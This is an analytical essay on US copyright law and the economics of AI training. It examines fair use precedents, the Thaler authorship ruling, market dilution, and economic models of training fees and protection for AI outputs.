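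*Sega* is the closest of these precedents to AI training, and both sides can cite it. It shows that copying can be fair even if it leads to competing works of the same kind. But Accolade needed only the functional parts of the code, and people wrote its games. The Ninth Circuit praised the resulting "growth in creative expression." A songwriter can argue that this growth justified the copying, and that a flood of machine-made lyrics would not be growth of the same kind. None of the precedents involved copying that led to competing expression with no human author, because machines of that time could not write a passable song. Judges therefore have no earlier case that settles whether the missing author matters.

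### What people make with AI models

The claim that AI outputs have no human author is the weakest step in the argument because, as CCIA stresses, *Thaler* did not rule out copyright in works that people make with AI's help. CCIA compares a model to a camera or a word processor, a tool whose user supplies the intent and makes the editorial choices. Researchers use such tools to combine findings from different fields, and lawyers use them to review long case files.

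EFF gives examples from the arts. Nettrice Gaskins used AI to make a portrait of the novelist Octavia Butler that went on display at San Francisco's airport. Ana Miljački, a professor of architecture at MIT, used AI in a film about Yugoslav war memorials. EFF thinks most works people call "AI-generated" are better described as AI-assisted.

These cases do not appear to be isolated. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation and Chamber of Progress* (2026) cites an April 2026 report that the head of the Copyright Office had counted 6,000 registrations of works that combine human and AI material, up from hundreds in January 2025.

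This evidence shows that some training leads to works with human authors. But 6,000 registrations is tiny next to the output of models that more than a billion people use. Most of those people never seek a copyright, so the figure is a poor measure of how much of the output has an author. CCIA says that works people create with generative AI "remain eligible for copyright protection", which goes too far if it means that a prompt alone is enough. The Copyright Office says that it isn't, and no court has yet disagreed.

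CCIA also replies to the point about incentives, arguing that although Claude may not respond to money, the people who build and use it do. A company invests in a model because it expects to sell access, and a writer uses one to finish a book sooner. This is true, but most technology companies could say the same about most products. It shows that the technology has an economic purpose, but not that copying novels without paying for them is necessary to that purpose.

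A judge will also have to choose which outputs to consider. Claude writes lyrics, but it also writes code and summarises reports, and a model that does so many things is easier to describe as a tool. The music publishers say these other uses are irrelevant. They rely on *Warhol*, in which the Supreme Court judged a specific use, and argue that the evidence doesn't show that training on their lyrics helped Claude write code. Anthropic replies that it trained Claude on the lyrics along with billions of other texts, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). Training on each text adjusts the same weights, so either side would find it hard to prove what the lyrics contributed. This could hurt Anthropic, because the defendant has to prove fair use.

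The Mosaic defendants have a different problem because one of their models, StoryWriter, was "designed to read and write fictional stories", according to a description quoted by the publishers' associations. Its outputs are much more comparable to the training books than a general-purpose chatbot's would be. However, some of the copying in the case may have no connection with any output, and an argument based on the authorship of outputs has little bearing on such copying. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *In re Mosaic LLM Litigation* reports that Breyer allowed a claim that Databricks copied books during the early development of a model called DBRX, even though the defendants said the authors had not alleged that it used them in the actual training.

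### The dispute over what counts as transformative

To win a case, copyright owners have to connect their general point about purpose to the statutory factors. The most natural place to do this is the first factor, where a court asks whether the use is transformative.

Both sides say *Warhol* supports them. The music publishers call the decision a "sea change" and argue that under it, a use with new meaning or expression can still fail the first factor if it has the same purpose as the original. They conclude that judges should be cautious about older, more generous decisions. EFF replies that in *Warhol* the Supreme Court reaffirmed its earlier fair use decisions, including *Google v. Oracle*. *Warhol* arguably did narrow the doctrine, because new expression alone is no longer enough. But it did not hold that a new kind of tool has the same purpose as the works its developer copied to build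 it.

Much of the disagreement comes from describing the purpose at different levels of detail. The publishers' associations say that books and language models both "communicate content that informs, educates, and entertains", a description so broad that it gives a cookbook and a thriller the same purpose. CCIA says that novels exist for people to read, while training derives "statistical parameters that no author owns and no human can even read". Nobody reads the magnetic pattern on a hard disk either, so by that standard hardly any use of a computer would share a purpose with a book.

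In *Warhol*, the Supreme Court used a description between these extremes, treating the photograph and the print as illustrations of Prince for magazine stories about him. In *Ross*, the Third Circuit likewise asked what the finished product was for, and found that headnotes and Ross's search tool both helped people find relevant law. If Breyer took this approach, he might find that StoryWriter's purpose is close to a novelist's and that a model for reviewing medical records has a very different one. CCIA's description of training as purely computational would also have helped Ross, which lost. That ruling does not bind Breyer, however.

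A court would also have to decide which outputs to use to judge the purpose. The publishers suing Anthropic say their investigators obtained exact or nearly exact lyrics to all 499 songs in the case by asking Claude for them. Those outputs would be simple substitutes for the originals. The publishers also complain about mixed-up versions of existing lyrics and about entirely new ones, where the argument from *Thaler* matters more because the lyrics may not infringe anything.

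The judge in that case has struggled with these differences. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reports that at one hearing she appeared open to the idea that training on lyrics was fair and said that "mash-up" lyrics might be fair use too. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reports that at a later hearing she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of outputs. Her questions suggest that she may reach different results for different kinds of lyrics. If she does, no general statement about machine authorship would settle the case.

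Scholars are similarly divided. Sag (2026), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, tells the court in the OpenAI litigation that training was "profoundly transformative" and that judges should measure this by a model's outputs under realistic conditions. He gives little weight to claims that a model "absorbs" the expressive value of its training data, which he considers vague. Jacqueline Charlesworth, a former general counsel of the Copyright Office, disagrees in *Generative AI's Illusory Case for Fair Use*. She argues that developers copy works for their expression, which makes training unlike the copying in the search and software cases. Daniel Gervais and his co-authors agree with her, and the publishers' associations quote them as saying that developers copy works for their "expressive and aesthetic value".

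Sag's test is useful because it depends on what users actually get. A judge applying it would give little weight to a lyric that appears only after an elaborate attack on the model, and a lot to one that appears when someone requests a song about a plane crash. Charlesworth's objection is harder to test, but it rests on a real difference from Google Books. Google would have wanted to index a badly written book as much as a good one, while a developer wants good writing because it improves the model's own writing. This difference would matter just as much if every output had a human author, so it supports the copyright owners but not their argument from *Thaler*.

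In *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, Edward Lee, the professor who supported Jason Allen's attempt to get copyright in a Midjourney picture, traces the practice of training to university researchers who discovered that models improved when they trained on larger and more varied datasets. Lee asks courts to consider whether that academic work had a fair use purpose. It may well have, since section 107 names scholarship and research among its examples. This history could help MosaicML, which according to CCIA released its MPT models free, with their code and weights, for researchers and developers. It helps a company that sells a chatbot less, because *Warhol* requires a court to judge the use in front of it. The company's use can therefore be unfair even if a university fairly copied the same books for an experiment.

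### Comparing a model with a student

Both sides can use a sentence from Judge Alsup's decision in *Bartz*. After comparing training to teaching schoolchildren to write, he wrote that the Copyright Act "seeks to advance original works of authorship, not to protect authors against competition". He meant this to support ruling for Anthropic. But section 102 protects "original works of authorship", and under *Thaler* the author of such a work must be human. A copyright owner could therefore argue that training does not advance the Act's purpose when it leads to outputs with no human author.

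The comparison with schoolchildren has the same difficulty. A child who reads widely and learns to write becomes an author and owns the copyright in her first short story, but a model trained on the same books does not become an author. Society accepts the competition that education creates partly because education produces more authors, and a judge could cite *Thaler* as a reason to treat training differently.

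Alsup's conclusion can hold despite this objection, for two reasons. First, his sentence was about which harms copyright prevents, and he thought competition from books that copy nothing was not one of them. That view doesn't depend on who writes the competing books. Second, a model's users can be authors themselves, so training may advance original works of authorship through them.

Two days later, in *Kadrey*, Chhabria rejected the comparison because of scale, not because a model isn't an author. He said that teaching children to write is nothing like building a product that lets one person generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take. This objection is better than the one from *Thaler* because it applies even if the person using the product rewrites each book enough to own the copyright in it. But it concerns the effect on the market, so it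 needs evidence that the competing works exist and sell.

Chhabria also thought that a model takes in a book very differently from a human reader. Mondaq's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* explains that he drew this contrast while holding that Meta's use was transformative. The contrast helped Meta because it showed that the company used the books for a different purpose than readers do. Developers therefore don't need to claim that models learn like people, and may do better without the claim.

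Hendrix (2026), in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, reports that OpenAI and Microsoft are defending their training in a New York court by arguing that their models "learn" from works rather than reproduce them. The judge, Sidney Stein, has accepted 56 amicus briefs.

A developer can say without contradiction that a model learns like a person and that its outputs have no author, because learning is how the model acquires an ability, while authorship is a legal status that depends on who made the work. A federal employee who learns to write by reading novels has still learned, even though the reports she writes for her job have no US copyright.

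The comparison has a different weakness, because the law doesn't excuse everything people do in order to learn. Reading a book doesn't infringe copyright because section 106 does not list reading among the owner's exclusive rights, but it does list copying. As the Copyright Office pointed out in its 2025 report on training, a student who photocopied every book in the library could not rely on fair use simply because her purpose was to learn. So even if a model learned exactly as a person does, the developer would still have to justify the copies. This objection doesn't depend on *Thaler*, and it is more damaging than the charge of inconsistency.

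The idea of the model as a learner is harder to reconcile with the idea of the model as a tool. Developers defend training by comparing the model to a student who has read widely and can now write something new, but their supporters answer the argument from *Thaler* by comparing it to a typewriter and saying that the user does the creating. In the lyrics case, Anthropic also argues that users, not the company, cause any output that contains lyrics. The publishers reply that Claude sometimes produced their lyrics for people who had not asked for them.

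These positions can be reconciled only if each is narrowed. A user can cause an output without being its author, just as someone who presses the button on a photocopier causes the copy but creates nothing. A model can acquire general abilities from its training data and still serve as a tool for someone's own project. But a developer can't treat the user's prompt as the source of the expression when the question is authorship, then treat the same expression as the model's own new writing when the question is whether training was transformative. The Copyright Office's view is that when someone obtains a poem with a one-line prompt, the system determines the expression. A developer that accepts this view can still argue that the poem copies nothing and that the public is better off with the model, but it can't also count the poem as a work of human authorship that its training helped to create.

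## Whether unowned outputs increase or reduce market harm

In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria called market effect the most important of the four fair use factors. He named three kinds of harm that a copyright owner might try to prove in an AI case: outputs that copy the owner's work or come very close to it, lost licence fees for training, and market dilution.

Whether anyone owns the outputs has almost no effect on the harm from copied text and affects lost licence fees only indirectly. It could affect dilution a good deal, but in two opposite ways, and the available evidence doesn't show which effect is stronger.

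Copyright does not protect owners from every loss of sales. The Supreme Court held in *Campbell* that if a savage parody kills demand for the original song, that loss doesn't count as market harm, because the harm has to come from substitution.

### Outputs that copy the work

If readers could get *The Lost Night* from a chatbot, some of them would not buy it. Both sides accept that this would be harm. Broadcasters told the U.S. Copyright Office that an AI system had reproduced a local station's news stories nearly word for word. The Office was also concerned about systems that look up articles while answering a question, because a good enough summary can leave the user with no reason to visit the publisher's site.

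Market harm depends partly on how much of a work people can see. Google Books let searchers see scattered snippets that could add up to 16% of a book, and the appeals court found no significant harm. It added that a continuous block of that length would raise a very different question. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria used the comparison with Google Books to show that the 50 or so words Llama could repeat from a book mattered little.

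An AI output that copies a chapter of a novel competes with the novel because it has the same words. The novelist would lose the same sales whether or not the output could be copyrighted.

A summary that takes only facts is different because other websites may be free to repost it if it has no owner, and a newspaper could then lose more readers. But copyright doesn't protect the facts in a news story, and the Google Books court said it doesn't protect against a sale lost because a snippet supplied a fact.

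### Lost licence fees

Chhabria rejected the authors' claim for lost licence fees as circular, since a developer owes a fee only if its use is unfair. Other courts have tried to limit this circularity by counting only fees from licensing markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". The U.S. Copyright Office applied that test to AI and found that such markets exist for some kinds of work. It cited press reports that Shutterstock, a stock-photo company, had made $104 million in a year from AI licensing, and that the academic publisher Wiley expected $44 million. The Office concluded that training without a licence counts against developers under the fourth factor if they could have bought a suitable one, but that there is no functioning market to harm if the barriers to licensing are insurmountable. Blog posts and online reviews may face such barriers, since finding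 and paying each writer could cost more than the text is worth.

Chhabria thought the existence of a licensing market was irrelevant. Under Ninth Circuit precedent, a copyright owner cannot count a lost fee for a transformative use as market harm, even if many others pay such fees. He did not doubt that a market could develop. Meta's head of generative AI had discussed spending up to $100 million on licences, but the company had difficulty getting them because individual authors, not publishers, usually held the rights. Chhabria expected that if the law required licences, publishers would collect those rights and sell them in bulk.

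Chhabria's rule is more consistent than the Copyright Office's. Some developers buy licences because they might lose in court, and a market that exists partly because the law is uncertain is weak evidence of what the law should be. The Office's test also gives developers a reason not to license, since each deal they sign helps to prove that a market exists. But Chhabria's rule works only after a court has found the use transformative. A court that saw the training as barely transformative, as the Third Circuit saw Ross's, would have less reason to ignore the licence fee.

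The circularity largely disappears when a company creates a dataset to sell to AI developers. If a developer takes it without paying, the company loses an ordinary sale of the product for its intended use. The Copyright Office considered lost sales particularly clear in that situation, provided copyright protects the contents or their arrangement.

The output ruling does not affect whether a court should count a lost licence fee, but it might affect how large the fee is. A film studio that wants exclusive rights in its scripts may pay less for a script-writing model if anyone can copy what the model writes. The developer would then earn less and might offer screenwriters less to train on their scripts. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft emails does not have this concern. So the effect on the fee depends on the developer's customers, and it is probably small for a general-purpose model.

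### Market dilution

Chhabria described dilution as indirect substitution. If a reader buys a romance novel written by a model instead of one written by a person, the human author loses a sale, even though the two books share no protected expression. The author can also lose sales when so many new titles fill an online shop that readers never notice her book.

He expected the harm to vary by author. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, while lesser-known biographies of Johnson might not. AI books would barely affect Agatha Christie's sales but could keep the next Agatha Christie from getting noticed. He thought news reports and gardening guides were more vulnerable than most novels because their readers mainly want accurate information and care less about who wrote it.

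The U.S. Copyright Office had reached a similar view the month before, while admitting that it was in "uncharted territory". It stressed the speed and scale of AI production and pointed to royalty pools, the sums that music streaming services divide among the songs people play. Every play of an AI song leaves a smaller share for the others. In one criminal case, prosecutors accused a musician of collecting more than $10 million by fraudulently streaming thousands of AI-generated songs. Other musicians' royalties fell even if no listener preferred the AI songs to theirs.

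The Office went further than Chhabria on style, saying that outputs in an author's style could harm her market even if they were not substantially similar to any of her works. This part of the theory is the hardest to reconcile with the rest of copyright law, which does not protect style as such. An author who could not sue a person for imitating her style could still cite a model's imitation as evidence of market harm in a suit against its developer.

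### Two opposite effects of having no copyright

Anyone may copy an AI novel that has no copyright and sell it for less or give it away. Human authors then face competition from more cheap books.

The same freedom reduces what the original producer can earn. Someone who pays for editing, a cover and advertising may see a rival sell the identical text the next day. Some producers will decide the work isn't worth doing, so fewer AI novels will appear.

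An example with invented figures shows how these effects can combine. Suppose producers could use AI to make 1,000 romance novels, and one in ten sales of an AI novel replaces a sale of a human author's novel. If the producers own the copyright, each title sells 100 copies at $3 and earns $300. Every title costs less than $300 to prepare, so the producers make all 1,000. Readers buy 100,000 AI novels, and human authors lose 10,000 sales.

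If nobody owns the novels, copiers push the price down to $1, and each title sells 250 copies because it is cheaper. But the original producer makes only 50 of those sales and earns $50, so titles that cost more than $50 to prepare are no longer profitable. The effect on market harm depends on how many titles cost less than $50 to prepare.

| | AI titles made | Copies sold per title | AI copies sold | Sales lost by human authors |
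|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Producers own the novels** | 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| **Nobody owns them; 300 titles cost under $50** | 300 | 250 | 75,000 | 7,500 |
| **Nobody owns them; 800 titles cost under $50** | 800 | 250 | 200,000 | 20,000 |

With these figures, the two effects cancel out if 400 titles still get made. The lack of copyright helps human authors if fewer are made and hurts them if more are.

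The example suggests that production costs matter more than the legal rule. If each novel needs weeks of human editing, a producer who can't stop copiers will often give up. But if a model can write a saleable novel for a few dollars, the producer loses little when someone copies it and can make another. As models get better and cheaper, the output ruling therefore deters fewer producers, and deterring them is the main way it could protect human authors.

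The one-in-ten assumption may also be wrong, and the share may change with the price. A person who buys a $1 novel on a whim might not otherwise have bought a human author's book. If only one in 25 sales of the $1 novels replaced a human author's sale, the loss in the last row would fall from 20,000 to 8,000, which is less than the loss when producers own the novels.

### How much copyright status matters in practice

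Much of the competition that worries Chhabria does not involve a producer who needs copyright. Someone who asks a chatbot when to prune roses may never buy a gardening guide. Nobody was planning to sell the chatbot's answer as a separate work, and the developer earns its money from access to the model, so the answer competes with the guide whether or not anyone owns it.

Producers who sell AI books can also get some protection. A person who rewrites a draft heavily enough can own the copyright in the changes, and a copier may be unable to tell which sentences that person wrote. Copying the book is then risky, even if most of it has no copyright. This risk reduces both effects in the example.

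The U.S. Copyright Office took a position on how ownership affects supply in a different context, when its January 2025 report on copyrightability considered whether Congress should create new protection for AI outputs. The Office wrote that if a flood of AI content drowned out human works, more protection "would undermine rather than advance the goals of the copyright system". The concern is that people would produce even more AI material if they could own it. In terms of the example, the Office worried about the number of titles made and gave less attention to the cheap copies that a lack of ownership allows.

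A developer could use that reasoning in a training case to argue that *Thaler* and the Office's registration policy already limit the supply of AI works, so the court should expect less dilution. The argument is reasonable, but the Office was already refusing to register purely machine-made works when it published its training report four months later, and it still saw a serious risk of dilution. The AI books that authors complain about on Amazon also appeared under that policy. The lack of copyright has not stopped people from producing such books, although they might have produced more if they could own them.

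Copyright owners also face a difficulty if they argue that free copying of AI outputs adds to market harm. Under the fourth factor, courts also consider what the public gains from the use, especially in new expression. An AI-generated novel that anyone can copy, translate or adapt without permission may offer the public more than one that a company controls. Developers will therefore probably argue that free circulation is a public benefit. In *Kadrey*, Chhabria found that the public benefits slightly favoured Meta, because training on books would probably help Llama's users create new expression.

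### Is dilution a harm that copyright recognises?

This matters only if courts accept dilution as market harm, and most of the legal argument is about whether they should. CCIA says in its *Mosaic* brief that neither the Supreme Court nor the Ninth Circuit has treated new, non-infringing expression as market harm. Chhabria's discussion of dilution was not necessary to his decision, since Meta won, so it is not a holding and does not bind other judges.

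Chhabria argued that precedents are missing because no earlier technology could produce millions of competing works from the copies its maker had taken. Earlier cases usually compared one original with one later work, and a single competing novel takes too few sales from another to matter. Tools such as Google Books could at most show people the original. His explanation is a good reason not to treat the lack of precedent as decisive, but it does not establish that the theory is right.

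*Sega* is a more serious obstacle. The Ninth Circuit said that a use does not cause market harm if it "simply enables the copier to enter the market for works of the same type". Chhabria answered that a model, unlike Accolade's games, benefits from the creative expression in the copied works. CCIA denies this. The parties disagree about the same point when they argue over the purpose of training, so a judge who has decided whether developers copy books for their expression has largely decided whether *Sega* applies.

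The text of the statute can be read either way. The U.S. Copyright Office reads section 107 as covering "any" effect on the potential market. Edward Lee points out in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that Congress wrote "the effect", and that *Campbell* excludes some effects. He also objects that dilution is a trademark concept, which Congress had to add to trademark law by statute. But the exclusion in *Campbell* was for criticism, which reduces demand for the original without offering a replacement, whereas an AI romance novel does offer one.

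In *U.S. Copyright Office's Draft Report On AI Training Errs On Fair Use*, republished by Techdirt, the Electronic Frontier Foundation questions whether books in the same genre replace one another. It doubts that fans of Julia Quinn, who wrote the *Bridgerton* novels, will settle for any romance novel a machine produces. Chhabria would probably agree about an author that famous, but the objection is weaker for a new author who has no loyal readers yet.

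### Harm to authors whose books the developer never used

CCIA's best argument is about causation. Suppose two novelists write similar thrillers, and a developer trains a model on the first novelist's book but not the second's. The model's users then publish hundreds of thrillers, and both novelists lose 5% of their sales. Nobody copied the second novelist's book, so copying it can't have caused her loss. If the first novelist would have lost the same 5% even if the developer hadn't used her book, it is hard to call her loss an effect of that use, which is what courts must consider under section 107.

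Removing one book from a dataset of millions would make almost no difference to the model, but under *Campbell*, courts judging market harm also ask what would happen if everyone did what the defendant did. Chhabria therefore treated the harm as the difference between the actual market and one in which developers could not train on copyrighted books without permission. A model trained only on old, out-of-copyright books, for example, would probably write worse modern thrillers.

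A novelist whose work a developer did not copy may suffer the same loss, but she has no infringement claim against that developer. Accepting market dilution as a form of harm would therefore not let every author sue every developer.

This answers part of CCIA's objection but leaves a problem of proof. Some of the AI books on sale would exist even if every developer had licensed its data or used only free material. A copyright owner can fairly count only the additional competition that unlicensed training makes possible. If a developer could show that a fully licensed model writes equally saleable thrillers, it would have a strong defence, however badly human authors were doing.

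Copyright status does not help separate those two amounts, because the thrillers from a fully licensed model would be unowned too.

### The constitutional objection

Lee argues that dilution would violate the Constitution. The Copyright Clause lets Congress give authors exclusive rights in "their respective Writings". In *Copyright Dilution Based on Wholly Non-Infringing Expression Is Unconstitutional* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026), where he summarises an essay on the subject, Lee says that authors cannot own genres or control other people's non-infringing works.

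His other argument is based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Copyright usually avoids close First Amendment review because fair use and the freedom to reuse ideas leave room for other speakers. Lee thinks dilution would change both safeguards. He concludes that courts would have to apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction, and that speculation about harm would not be enough. He also accuses the Copyright Office of discriminating against people who create with AI, noting in *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training* that the Office cited a writers' association that called AI material "trash".

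Lee compares AI with digital photography. People took an estimated 1.5 trillion photographs in 2022, which made life harder for professional photographers, and nobody thinks copyright law should have prevented it. The comparison is useful because ownership made no difference there either. People generally own the copyright in their snapshots, and they still took enormous numbers of them. But camera makers did not build their products by copying photographers' pictures, so they never needed a fair use defence.

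That difference also weakens the constitutional argument. A court that counted dilution against a developer would be ruling on the developer's copying. It would not forbid anyone to publish an AI-assisted novel or give existing novelists any right in that novel. Chhabria emphasised that a developer that loses on fair use can usually continue by paying for licences. Lee's concern is stronger if a court orders a model destroyed, because people who used it to speak lawfully would lose it.

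The First Amendment argument does not depend on whether the speaker owns a copyright. A pamphlet is still protected speech after its author gives up all rights in it. A developer can therefore accept *Thaler* and still make Lee's argument.

### What the evidence shows

The plaintiffs in *Kadrey* gave Judge Chhabria little more than reports that AI-written books were flooding Amazon. To find market harm from that evidence, he would have had to assume that people could and would use Llama to write such books, that readers would buy them instead of human-written books, including the plaintiffs' own, and that training on copyrighted works had made Llama meaningfully better at writing them. The *Mosaic* plaintiffs may have a similar problem. According to CCIA, they rely on general press coverage and appear to have no example of a competing work from the defendants' models.

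Meta's expert found that the release of Llama 3 in April 2024 had no discernible effect on sales of the plaintiffs' books or of other books in the training data. The study covered only a short period after the release, and most of the plaintiffs were well-known authors, the group least likely to suffer from dilution. It is reasonable evidence that Llama 3 did not quickly reduce those books' sales, but it provides little evidence about the effect on new authors or the effect of the much stronger models available now.

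Figures for whole industries are even less informative. Lee cites Universal Music's revenue of $3.31 billion in the first quarter of 2025, up 9.5%, as a sign that music is thriving. But revenue can rise while AI songs take a share of it, and a large record company's results do not show how an unknown songwriter is doing. Universal alleges that some songs made with Suno, an AI music generator, have passed two million streams. That would show that people play AI songs, but not which songs they would have played otherwise.

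*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) comes closer to testing whether copying an author's books makes a model a better competitor. In the study, AI models and writers with graduate training in creative writing produced excerpts of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 award-winning authors. Readers chose between the excerpts without knowing which were written by AI.

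When the models had only a prompt, expert readers strongly preferred the human writing, with an odds ratio for quality of 0.13 (a figure below 1 favours the human writers). After the researchers trained ChatGPT further on each author's complete works, expert readers preferred the AI excerpts, with an odds ratio of 1.87. The extra training and the writing cost a median of $81 per author, which the researchers put at 99.7% less than a professional writer would typically earn.

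The experiment supports the claim that training on an author's books can produce a better substitute for her writing. It also answers CCIA's causation argument for this kind of training, since the improvement came from the author's own books. But most lawsuits concern general training on millions of works, where one author's contribution is far smaller. The readers also judged short excerpts and did not buy anything, and the ability to imitate a page of a novel may not extend to sustaining a plot.

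Neither the sales evidence nor the blind comparison isolates the effect of copyright status. Meta's expert looked at sales before anyone could have tested a different ownership rule, and the readers in the experiment had no reason to care who owned the excerpts. To measure the effect, researchers would need similar AI works that could be copyrighted in one market but not in another. The UK protects some computer-generated works that the US does not, but online shops sell the same books in both countries, so a producer may consider both sets of rules when deciding whether to make a book. Comparing copyrighted and uncopyrighted AI books would not isolate the effect either, because the copyrighted ones contain more human work and may sell better for that reason.

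## What happens when the two rules are set together

Courts and the U.S. Copyright Office have treated the two questions separately. The Office's survey of economic research topics, *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, ed., 2025), covers them in separate chapters. But Congress could decide both in one statute, and would then need to know whether the best training rule depends on the output rule.

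In *Generative AI and Copyright* (2024, revised December 2025), Yang and Zhang built an economic model of how to set the two rules together. They conclude that if plenty of unused training data is left, a legislature can set the training rule without considering the output rule. If AI companies need newly made human work, free training works best in their model with weak protection for outputs, while strong protection for outputs calls for paying the people whose work trains the models.

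### The choices in Yang and Zhang's model

The model has a regulator, an AI company and a large group of creators, and it covers two periods. The regulator first sets two numbers. The training fee, *f*, is what the company pays for each human work it trains on, so *f* = 0 means free training. Output protection, *φ*, is the protection an AI-made work gets as a fraction of what a human-made work gets. *φ* is always above zero because people can earn something from AI-made work without copyright, for example by selling it directly to a publisher.

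In the first period, each creator makes a work by hand, makes one with the company's AI, or makes nothing. The company then gathers training data and improves its model. In the second period, a larger group of creators faces the same choice with the improved model.

Creators differ in skill, *x*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is the chance that a work made by hand turns out well. Only good works sell. Apart from any training fee, a creator expects to earn:

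- by hand: *βx* − *c*<sub>H</sub>
- with AI: *φβ*[*λX* + (1 − *λ*)*x*] − *c*<sub>A</sub> − *p*
- by making nothing: 0

Here *β* is the share of a work's value that copyright lets its owner collect, *X* is the quality of the AI model, and *λ* is how much the result depends on the model rather than the user. The two *c* terms are the creator's own costs, which are lower with AI, and *p* is the price of using the AI.

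Given these payoffs, what creators do depends on their skill. The most skilled creators work by hand, those in the middle use AI, and the least skilled make nothing, although one or two of these groups can be empty. A better or cheaper AI model, or stronger copyright protection for AI outputs, leads more people to use AI.

Competition keeps the AI company from making a profit, so it chooses the combination of quality and price that its users value most among those that don't lose it money. Each improvement in quality takes more data than the last. Only good human-made work counts as data, and it can come from an old stock or from the first period.

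Some evidence suggests that copyright protection for AI outputs affects what people earn. Yang and Zhang cite research by Li, Cheah and Kim, who found that prices for AI art projects on large freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after a US trial court held that AI-generated art had no copyright.

### When old training data is plentiful

Yang and Zhang give video generation as an example of a field where developers still have a large stock of unused material. They prove that free training in such a field produces the best second-period model, the highest creator income in that period and the highest total welfare, which they define as the sum of company profit, creator income and consumer benefit. The company relies on old works, so a fee raises its costs without persuading anyone to make new ones.

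Stronger output protection always raises creators' income in this setting, but it can hurt consumers because creators keep more of each work's value. If the first-period model is good enough, free training combined with full output protection maximises both creator income and total welfare. Free training remains the best rule for welfare at every level of output protection, so the regulator can choose it before deciding the output rule.

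Creators of the old works may find this unsatisfying. In the model, a fee paid to them is a transfer that leaves total welfare unchanged, so the argument that they deserve payment for work already done carries no weight.

### When the company needs new human work

Yang and Zhang think text models are closer to the opposite situation, because developers have already used most of the old text. A training fee then affects the supply of new human work as well as the company's costs. If the first-period model is so good that nobody would work by hand under free training, a fee leads to a second-period model that is as good or better. But if the fee is too high, the company buys nothing and the model doesn't improve. Under free training, stronger protection for AI outputs leads to a worse second-period model, because creators switch to AI and the company has less human work to train on.

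A worked case shows how the rules interact. The paper's own numerical example assumes no old data and a first-period model with a quality of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Solving the equations with its values gives the following second-period quality for two fees and two levels of output protection:

| | Free training | Fee of 0.2 per work |
|---|---|---|
| **AI works get 30% of full protection** | 0.89 | 0.68 |
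| **AI works get full protection** | 0.40 | 0.83 |

When training is free and protection is 30%, the most skilled creator expects to earn 0.30 by hand and only about 0.07 with AI. The top 44% of creators work by hand, and the company trains on all their good work without paying.

Suppose Congress then grants AI works full protection but leaves training free. Even the most skilled creator now expects 0.33 with AI, more than the 0.30 from working by hand. So everyone uses AI, nobody makes new training data, and the model does not improve.

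Adding the fee fixes this. The most skilled creator can now earn 0.50, including the fee, by working by hand. The top 30% of creators return to working by hand, and the company buys all their good work because users with full protection will pay for a better model.

But the same fee does harm if protection stays at 30%. AI-made works earn so little that users won't pay much for improvements. About half of creators work by hand, and the company buys only around a third of their good work, so the model ends up worse than under free training.

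Yang and Zhang find the same pattern for consumer benefit and total welfare. They show this reversal with numerical examples rather than a general proof, so the level of protection at which a fee starts to help could be quite different in a real market.

The best fee also depends on the government's priorities. When data is scarce, a government that cares most about AI progress should set a higher fee than one that cares most about consumers, because the fee brings in the human work that improves the model. This contradicts the usual assumption that a pro-AI government should make training free.

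For the United States, Yang and Zhang reason that if courts treat training as fair use, the fee for training data stays at zero, and a government that wants better AI should then keep copyright protection for AI outputs low. *Thaler* and the two California rulings from June 2025 produced roughly this combination. But low output protection is the best available choice only once training is free. In their example, being unable to charge a fee significantly reduces both AI progress and total welfare.

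### What could change the result

The model requires that people can tell human work from AI work. Yang and Zhang think labelling laws in China and California, better detection tools and penalties for fraud make this reasonable. But *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026) warns that if a platform pays for training data without a reliable detection tool, creators may submit large amounts of AI material to collect a bigger share of the fee, which would then pay for the material it was supposed to replace.

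Yang and Zhang also assume that only human work improves a model, although they say their main conclusions hold as long as human work helps more than AI-made work. They leave out feedback from users, which developers also train on. If feedback or AI-made data worked as well as new human writing, there would be no shortage of training data for a fee to solve.

A more serious omission is competition between works. In the model, a good novel earns the same amount no matter how many other novels appear, so there is no market dilution. The model also leaves out readers who ask a chatbot for an answer instead of buying a book. Including either effect would probably make free training look worse for human creators, even where old data is plentiful.

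The model also fits a legislature setting a rate better than it fits a judge applying section 107, because the judge does not set a fee in advance.

### Why strict rights may still underpay creators

If courts rejected fair use, creators would have a right to bargain, but they might not get a good price. In *Market Design for AI*, Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026) argue that neither free training nor strict copyright gives people enough reason to create.

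They model many creators selling to one AI company. Creators decide how much effort to put in, and each extra unit costs them more than the last. When training is free, creators put in none, but this follows directly from the assumption that the AI company is their only source of income. Yang and Zhang's creators also sell to the public, so many of them still work by hand when training is free.

Under strict rights, suppose one creator's work overlaps with nobody else's, each unit of effort adds 1 to the company's revenue, and *h* units cost the creator *h*²/2. The best amount of effort for everyone together is 1 unit, because any further effort costs more than it adds. At a price of 1 per unit, the creator would supply that amount, but the company would make no profit. At a price of 0.5, the creator supplies half as much and the company keeps 0.25, the most it can make. A company with no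 rival buyers will therefore choose the lower price.

The shortfall is largest for original creators. Those who follow common trends repeat much of what others have already supplied, so even an ideal market would buy little effort from each of them. In a very large market made up only of such creators, the company buys about 79% of the ideal effort, compared with about 50% from a highly original creator. Dai and colleagues call this an "originality penalty", meaning that the effort bought from original creators falls further below the level best for society, not that their work gets a lower price.

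The problem can get worse as AI improves. Trend-following creators rely on AI more, their work becomes more alike, and the company will pay less for it. If the company pays all creators the same price, original creators may leave, and the model's quality then reaches a point where adding more similar work can't improve it.

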